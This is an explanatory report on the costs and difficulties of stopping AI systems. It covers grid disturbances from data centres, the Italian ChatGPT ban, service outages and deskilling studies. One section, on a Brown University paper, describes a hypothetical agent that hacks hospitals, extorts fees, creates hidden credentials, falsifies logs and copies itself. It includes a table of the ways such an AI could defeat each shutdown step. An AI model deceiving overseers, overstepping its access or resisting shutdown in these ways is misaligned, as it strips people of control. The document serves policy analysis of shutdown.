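The autopilot had stopped as its designers intended, because it could not fly safely without reliable speed readings. The fallback was weak because the pilots, though qualified and present, got no notice and had not practised the fairly simple task they had to take over. Researchers have also studied this problem in drivers who take over from automated cars. A crude automatic mode that held pitch and thrust for a minute might have given the crew time to work out what had gone wrong.

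### How losing a large load disturbs the grid

When a data centre stops drawing power, it can affect people who have never used its computers. A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at each moment. If a large customer disconnects suddenly, generators are left producing more power than customers are using.

The frequency rises, because generators speed up. Most of them are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. The power that no longer goes to the customer goes into spinning them faster. Their stored energy *E* is proportional to the square of the frequency *f*, so an excess of power Δ*P* raises the frequency at a rate of

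d*f*/d*t* = *f*·Δ*P* / (2*E*).

Suppose the machines on a large grid store 1.5 million megawatt-seconds of energy. Losing 1,500 megawatts of load would raise the frequency by 60 × 1,500 / (2 × 1,500,000) = 0.03 Hz in the first second. Controllers called governors then reduce the generators' power and stop the rise. On a grid with a tenth of the stored energy, the frequency would climb ten times as fast, leaving the governors less time.

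The voltage also rises, because power lines lose less of it. The drop in voltage along a line is roughly (*RP* + *XQ*)/*V*, where *P* and *Q* are the active and reactive power flowing through the line, *R* and *X* are its resistance and reactance, and *V* is the voltage. If *P* and *Q* suddenly fall, the drop shrinks, and customers still connected at the far end get a higher voltage. Equipment that operators had switched on to support the voltage under heavy load now pushes it too high. According to POWER Magazine, some generators may also be running at their minimum output already, unable to reduce it further.

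### Data centres that left the grid in Virginia

The largest published cases come from Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs the July 10, 2024 incident there in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line's automatic controls disconnected it, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault persisted, so nearby customers had six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protective equipment worked correctly each time.

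Many of the data centres had their own protection systems that counted the voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute would switch a data centre to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, about 16 seconds after the first, roughly 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment to lower it. NERC says that neither rise threatened reliability, but that grid operators plan for losing large generators, not for losing this much load at once. It also warns that the data centres could cause trouble when they reconnect unless they do so at a controlled rate.

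For the grid, these were spurious trips, because each data centre disconnected to protect itself from a fault that other equipment had already dealt with. They also show how independent stop functions can fail together. The data centres had different owners, but many used the same rule and all were exposed to the same dips.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical fault took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee,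 said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early."

In both events the computers kept running, so users of the AI systems in those buildings probably noticed nothing. Deliberately shutting down the same buildings would disturb the grid just as much and would also cut off the AI services. Halting the models through software might not avoid the disturbance, because idle processors draw much less power. But the grid absorbed a loss of 3,800 MW with no warning, so stopping one ordinary data centre is unlikely to endanger a grid of that size, though stopping many large ones in the same region at once could.

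Even a few minutes' warning would help. Data centres drawing 3,000 MW would take half an hour to shut down if they reduced their demand by 100 MW a minute, and generators could reduce their output to match. Half an hour might be too long to leave a dangerous AI system running. But if the system can do harm only through a computer network, its operator could disconnect it from the network immediately and power down the machines gradually.

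### What NERC has required since

NERC has so far required very little of data centres. It set up a task force in August 2024, then issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended practices to grid companies. The companies' replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for dealing with data centre loads.

On May 4, 2026, it issued a stronger alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include:

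- collecting data on how each data centre will respond to a disturbance;
- studying what would happen if several dropped off together;
- working with data centres to improve their "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance;
- setting up direct communication with them, so that operators can give instructions in an emergency.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3. But the alert states that it does not oblige them to carry out the actions, and that nobody will be penalized for not doing so.

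On July 16, six days before the larger event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. Minimum ride-through requirements are the rules most likely to prevent a repeat, but PJM says the first set will not include them and expects them in 2027.

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, up from 20 MW and 60 kilovolts in NERC's earlier draft. The change means less work for some smaller firms, but twenty exempt sites of 40 MW each could still drop 800 MW together if they used the same protective settings. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals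 to FERC in November. PJM filed its proposal on November 16 and says it aims to keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026).

These rules would make data centres less likely to drop off the grid by accident, and they shouldn't make it harder to disconnect one on purpose. The communication links could make a planned disconnection safer, because an operator warned of a shutdown can prepare for it.

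### Why cutting the power may not stop the AI

Virginia's data centres kept computing after they left the grid, so cutting grid power may not stop a dangerous AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off such a system's electricity fast enough. They consider a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, and suggest that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a far worse emergency.

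Colgan and colleagues place cutting grid power last among six responses, because it is the "least precise and costliest".

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
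| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

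In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's version or the machines it runs on.

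Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could make all of the first five steps fail by deceiving the people in charge or compromising the equipment that would carry out their orders. That is plausible for an AI that is resisting shutdown, but such an AI might also copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Cutting the power is therefore useful only against a system that can defeat the earlier steps but can't escape, and nobody knows how common that combination would be.

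Backup power further limits the usefulness of cutting a data centre's grid supply. Batteries take over immediately but last only long enough for generators to start, and the generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Someone has to switch off the generators too, which usually requires access to the site. An official who has that access and a cooperative operator could shut down the facility without involving the grid. Officials would be most tempted to cut the supply when the operator refuses to help, but that operator would also leave the generators running. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act voluntarily, though a court order takes time.

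If a utility disconnected a substation that supplied both the data centre and the surrounding district, homes and shops would lose power at once while the AI system kept running on backup generators. Banning the generators would be a bad solution, because they also protect the data centre's honest customers when the grid fails by accident.

### Other tenants in the building

Shutting down the building stops the AI and everything else running there. In the paper's example, the agent runs in a colocation data centre, where many firms rent space for their own machines. If the agent uses 2 MW of the building's 60 MW of computing, a full shutdown takes 58 MW away from other tenants. The proposed UK powers over data centres would have the same problem.

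Operators may be able to cut power more selectively, depending on how the building distributes it. NERC's review of the 2024 event describes two common designs for battery backup: centralised units that typically supply 2 to 5 MW each, and decentralised units of 3 to 4 kW that sit in individual racks. With the decentralised design, an operator could in principle switch off the agent's racks and leave other tenants' racks running, whereas isolating a centralised unit might cut off dozens of tenants.

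To shut down an agent, a data centre operator needs to know which machines it is using. That may be simple if the agent's owner rents particular racks, but cloud companies often move customers' work between machines, so a list from last week may be wrong. Colgan and colleagues count locating the agent among the main obstacles to a shutdown. They note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be running in many smaller and less visible places. If the operator can't find the right racks in time, it has to choose between leaving the agent running and cutting off every tenant in the building.

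## Bans, outages and surveys: effects across many users

Researchers can use bans and outages to estimate how much a typical user loses when an AI service stops, which incident reports about one company or one road don't measure. A ban or an outage removes the service for reasons unrelated to how anyone's work is going, so researchers can compare people who lose access with people who keep it. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't is less reliable, because the two groups differ in other ways.

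The usual calculation is called a difference in differences:

effect = (change among people who lost access) − (change among people who kept it).

Suppose Italian programmers produce 10 percent less after a ban, while French programmers produce 7 percent less because Easter is coming. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference, a fall of 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that output would have changed equally in both groups without the ban, and that the ban did not affect French programmers. If French programmers had to wait for Italian colleagues, their output would fall too, and the calculation would understate the damage.

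### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it broke privacy law. The regulator gave no warning, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

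Three weeks after Italy banned ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the ban had halved Italian programmers' output for two working days, and that output had recovered by the third. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

That result came from one measure, the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Total activity and two other measures of output showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. The estimate was also imprecise, with a standard error compatible with a relative fall of anywhere from about 9 to 91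 percent.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study by the same two economists, replaced this one. It added Spain and raised the sample to over 36,000 users. It compared the four working days after the ban with the same four days a week earlier and found no significant effect on overall output. However, Italians' daily chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or task) fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4 percent, or almost a third.

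Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. But they can't rule out that ChatGPT had simply been distracting the novices.

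The ban was mild for programmers, who could still use the chatbots Claude and Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, also jumped in Italy. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so everyone in the study had recently worked without it. The result is now mostly of historical interest because coding agents do far more of the work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

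The loss measured by a study like this also depends on the alternatives people have at the time. If a firm lets its translators go over three years, a one-day ban in the first year would do little damage, but the same ban in the fourth year might stop its work. A study of either ban would not count the translators' departure as a harm.

### Financial analysts and share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected financial analysts. They compared analysts based in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian company, so any change in the company's fortunes affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that their forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts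 whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares also widened. Every investor who trades pays that cost, including those who have never used ChatGPT. Most studies of bans and outages look only at users, so they would miss this kind of harm.

The 2023 working paper reports that Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could most readily do or assist lost about 9 percent of their value relative to less exposed firms. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. Four weeks without a chatbot seem unlikely to explain the loss, since the exposed firms hadn't noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have lost confidence because they were unsure about future regulation. If so, an unexpected order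 can cause losses that continue after the regulator lifts it, and a published rule about when regulators may stop a service might prevent some of them. The abstract of the 2025 article doesn't include the 9 percent figure.

### ChatGPT outages and trading

Because outages recur, researchers can measure the effect of losing an AI system many times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that share trading fell when ChatGPT was down. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during an outage, when investors had the most to read.

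A second study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, gives a similar figure for small investors. It compared trading in five-minute intervals inside and outside ChatGPT outages, and found that retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages and the number of trades by 6.3 percent. The effect remained when outages shorter than half an hour and days with company news were excluded. The two studies support each other, though they may cover some of the same outages.

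Lower trading volume during outages shows that investors relied on ChatGPT, but it is little evidence of how much they lost. An investor who waits an hour and then makes the same trade may lose nothing, though the market may work less well in the meantime. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that variance ratios rose during outages. A variance ratio compares how much prices move over a long period with how much they would move if the shorter movements within it were independent. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that prices were absorbing information more slowly.

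People also behave differently in an outage than they would after a permanent shutdown. They expect the service back soon, so many wait even when they could switch to another service. Outage studies may therefore overstate the loss in the first hour of a shutdown and miss the work of finding, testing and learning a replacement.

### What happens when coding tools fail

More recent evidence comes from automated trading software on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records when someone releases a new trading program and every trade it makes. This let Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, study building software separately from running it, for the same group of traders, over 22 months from January 2025.

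An eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic reduced the number of traders releasing a new program to 67 percent of its usual level that day. The number was 82 percent of the usual level on the second day, 66 percent on the third and 123 percent on the fourth, perhaps because traders were finishing delayed work. Over the four days, release activity fell by about 15 percent, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 31 percent. The same traders' releases of other kinds of program barely changed.

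Programs already in use kept trading during outages. Across all 17 AI developers in the data, arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets) continued at 99 percent of its usual rate, plus or minus about 3 points. However, forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell to between 22 and 51 percent of their normal rate, depending on the comparison. These sales happen only when prices move sharply, and Wu does not explain the drop.

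A firm that uses AI to build its software may therefore lose only a few days of new features in an outage, but a firm whose software calls a model to answer each customer loses the service itself. Data on trading programs can't show how bad that would be, because the programs must act within milliseconds, too fast to depend on calls to a language model. The blockchain also doesn't record which traders use AI tools.

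Wu cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster even when it went down. This suggests they had learned from the assistant rather than become dependent on it, though other workers may lose skills.

The Fable 5 suspension lasted nearly 19 days, far too long for Wu's main sample, in which nothing lasted more than 24 hours. It is also harder to study than Italy's ban because it affected every country at once and came after only three days of use.

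### How often AI services fail

To study outages, Wu built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 companies between January 2025 and October 2026. The table covers the 17 companies that train their own models. The last three columns include only disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. The average lengths are calculated from Wu's totals.

| Supplier | All incidents | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Average length |
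|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Nine Chinese suppliers | 1,151 | 96 | 286 | 3.0 hours |
| Six other suppliers | 557 | 135 | 575 | 4.3 hours |

Anthropic had such a disruption about every two days and OpenAI about every four. Most were probably partial, since a supplier may log an incident when one model returns more errors than usual. Suppliers also differ in how much they report, so the table is a poor guide to which is most reliable. The last three columns exclude shorter incidents, such as the 45-minute failure of Anthropic's chat service on June 18, during the Fable 5 suspension (Anthropic, *Service disruption on Claude services*, 2026).

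The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Claude users on Reddit were discussing how to build around the supplier's instability. Frequent outages give customers unplanned practice, and suggest that most can already survive a stop of a few hours. A developer that halts a model for three hours to investigate a fault would therefore probably do about as much harm as an ordinary outage. But this practice prepares customers only for short interruptions. Software that keeps retrying until the model responds will recover after an outage, but it won't work if the model is withdrawn.

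The record can't rule out rare disasters either. Even if none of the 709 disruptions in the table led to a death, the true chance of a death could still be as high as 0.4 percent per disruption, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With almost 390 disruptions a year, that rate would mean one or two fatal disruptions annually.

Perhaps nobody is counting such deaths. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a worldwide failure of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in July 2026. The entry, which is at least partly AI-generated, concludes that the outage itself caused no harm as the monitor defines it. That may be correct, but it would be hard to tell from news reports of an outage whether it caused harm.

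### Whether suppliers fail together

Using a second supplier should help a great deal if the two suppliers fail independently. On Wu's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic each had disruptions for up to 40 hours a month. If their failures were unrelated, both would have disruptions at once for only about two hours a month.

Shared causes would raise that figure. In Wu's data, 27 percent of the disruptions with a stated cause came from a cloud company that the AI supplier relied on, and two suppliers may rely on the same company. But 95 percent of status reports gave no cause, so that share comes from a small and perhaps unusual minority. Infrastructure was also the main cause in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined Microsoft's services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of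 infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations. Only infrastructure failures seem likely to hit several suppliers at once.

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual, though outages in general are common. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the suppliers' explanations:

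- OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and said it had applied a fix by 8:17, though a second period of errors followed.
- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16.
- SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure affected at least one other company. Xinhua found no confirmation that the three outages shared a cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they overlapped by chance or because of a shared dependency that outsiders can't see. Customers can't plan around such a dependency if suppliers don't disclose it.

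The outages that morning also showed that having several suppliers gives only limited protection. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor blamed its own problems that day on the failures of Grok and Claude, despite its choice of models. Cheng had told Lee that fears of one AI tool's outage shutting down the stock market were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". They are available on most days, and even on September 3 investors could have used Google's Gemini, which had only limited trouble.

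Deliberately shutting down one supplier could cause others to fail too. Suppose one supplier handles half of all requests and two others handle a quarter each. If the largest shuts down and its customers split evenly between the other two, each of those will have twice its normal load. Overload already accounts for 19 percent of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry. Even a short wind-down would help, because the remaining suppliers could add capacity or decide in advance to serve hospitals first.

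### Hospitals in the CrowdStrike failure

The closest measured case of many critical users losing software at once didn't involve AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for hospital services that stopped responding that day. They found disruptions at about a third of the more than 2,200 US hospitals they could observe. Staff or patients use over 200 of the failed services directly in care.

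External scans can't establish whether CrowdStrike caused each failure or whether any patient was harmed. But they show how one supplier's mistake can affect hundreds of unconnected hospitals, and a widely used medical AI model could create the same risk.

The comparison with the CrowdStrike outage overstates the danger from losing an AI model in one respect. CrowdStrike's update disabled whole computers, including some that staff would have used as a fallback. A hospital that loses only the model that drafts its letters still has its patient records, monitors and telephones.

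In other respects, the comparison with the CrowdStrike outage understates the risk. Hospitals have long practised working on paper because their record systems sometimes fail, but probably few have practised working without an AI system that reads scans or decides which messages are urgent. CrowdStrike also issued a fix the same day, although technicians had to repair many machines by hand. If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous, there may be no fix, and each hospital would have to find and test a replacement while competing with other hospitals for the same few suppliers and technicians.

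### Who has a tested fallback

Independent surveys of how many organisations are ready to lose an AI system suddenly are hard to find, even for banks and hospitals. ITPro cites a survey that Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, ran for its own annual report. Of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79 percent said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60 percent. The company benefits when readers worry about such gaps, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

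The Kiteworks survey also measures whether organisations can stop an agent, which is different from whether they can manage without it, so its figure can't show how many lack both abilities. Those organisations would tend to stop an agent too late and suffer more when they did.

Financial and health regulators could ask organisations when they last ran a process for a day without its AI system, how much of the work got done, and how long the changeover took. The answers would give rough estimates of how much harm an immediate stop would cause and how quickly notice would reduce it, both of which are still guesswork for most AI systems. Asking managers only whether they have a fallback would probably produce too many confident answers, since they could count a plan that nobody has tried.

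## People who lose an AI they relied on: experiments, clinical data and companion apps

Many organisations would fall back on their own staff if an AI system stopped. If the staff can still work as well as they did before they had the AI, the organisation loses only what the AI added. But if they have become worse at the job, the organisation is worse off than if it had never adopted the system.

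Researchers can measure the shortfall by comparing people with their own earlier performance or with similar people who never used AI. A student who lets a chatbot do the algebra exercises may fall behind classmates without losing any skill. An employer with experienced staff should worry mostly about lost skills, while one that gives beginners AI from their first day should worry about skills they never learn.

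### A trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students access to AI for mathematics practice and then took it away. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the setting as about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, students practised with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any resources. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three arms:

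- GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT;
- GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model, GPT-4, with instructions written with help from teachers;
- no AI.

During practice, GPT Base users scored 48 percent higher than students without AI, and GPT Tutor users scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students.

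GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem and gave hints without revealing the answer, so students still had to do some of the work. GPT Base solved the whole problem on request, sometimes wrongly, and many students copied what it wrote.

The students with the larger gain during practice had the smaller loss on the exam, so a manager can't infer from a rise in output how badly staff would cope without the AI. Asking the staff may not help either, because students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

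The trial measured what students learned, so it is mainly evidence about the long-term effects of using AI. It doesn't show that anyone became worse at mathematics than before, or that losing the AI suddenly did more harm than losing it gradually would have.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) matches an abrupt shutdown more closely. It reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants had three more problems to solve alone. The other group worked without AI throughout.

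The table gives the results for the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI / never AI | Skipped: earlier AI / never AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so both groups were interrupted. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to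 6, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance.

The researchers also compared participants' final scores with their pretest scores. In the AI group, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than in the pretest. The control group's score barely changed, and people who had asked for hints improved slightly. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

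The results on giving up may not apply to emergency work, because an ambulance dispatcher who loses an AI system has much stronger reasons to keep trying than the participants did. The participants received the same payment however many fraction problems they solved or skipped, and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts hours or days. If it fades within an hour, an organisation could cover it with extra staff at the changeover. The experiments also had no group given advance warning, so they can't show how much of the loss a wind-down would prevent.

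### Writing and coding trials

Other trials found that people did better on their own after using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. They then took one test without AI immediately and another a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though by less on the second. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

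Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had to read on their own before using the tutor did worse than those with unrestricted access. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that restrictions protect learning. A chatbot that supplies the answer to an equation may leave less for the student to learn than a tutor that explains a textbook does.

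*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 programmers were asked to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz taken without it, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked alone. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who handed over the whole task. The trial was small, and a quiz about an unfamiliar library provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers would forget how to write code.

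Across these trials, how people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. An AI system that completes a task without showing its steps would therefore tend to leave people less able to do the task themselves after a shutdown than one that helps them do it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Doctors who learned their skills before AI arrived provide a better test of whether people lose existing abilities. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI to help spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months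 before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before AI's introduction and eight after. The study was too small to show whether the missed growths would lead to more cancer.

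The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection. She also notes that the doctors' detection rates were low by American standards.

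On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, not significantly different from the rate before AI arrived. This result fits two explanations. Perhaps AI weakened the doctors' unaided work and made up only part of the loss when it was on. Or perhaps the busier period lowered detection on all days by about 6 points and AI restored about 3 of them. A control group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

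Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software to mark a growth. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term version of this "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a job less and give more attention to others. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. After a shutdown, a doctor might correct a habit within days but could need retraining to recover a lost skill. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors agree that their study generates a hypothesis rather than proving one.

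In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
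|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, permanently removing an AI system would do less lasting damage than we would expect from the Polish figures.

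The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they probably never depended on it. The confidence interval for this group also includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from AI, but they gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Because the final phase combined months of work, its average could also hide a drop in performance that lasted only a week after the AI was removed, which is when a sudden shutdown would do most of its harm.

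Neither study involved doctors unexpectedly losing an AI system they were counting on during a procedure. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, raises that possibility and gives cyberattacks as an example of a cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about lost clinical skills only in the Polish study.

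### Taking the wheel and driving well

Research on automated cars measures sudden handovers, usually in a simulator. The car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else. It then sounds an alarm, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to steer or brake.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take control back from the automation, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and slower when they had a phone or tablet in their hands. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that, without time pressure, 26 drivers took between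 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

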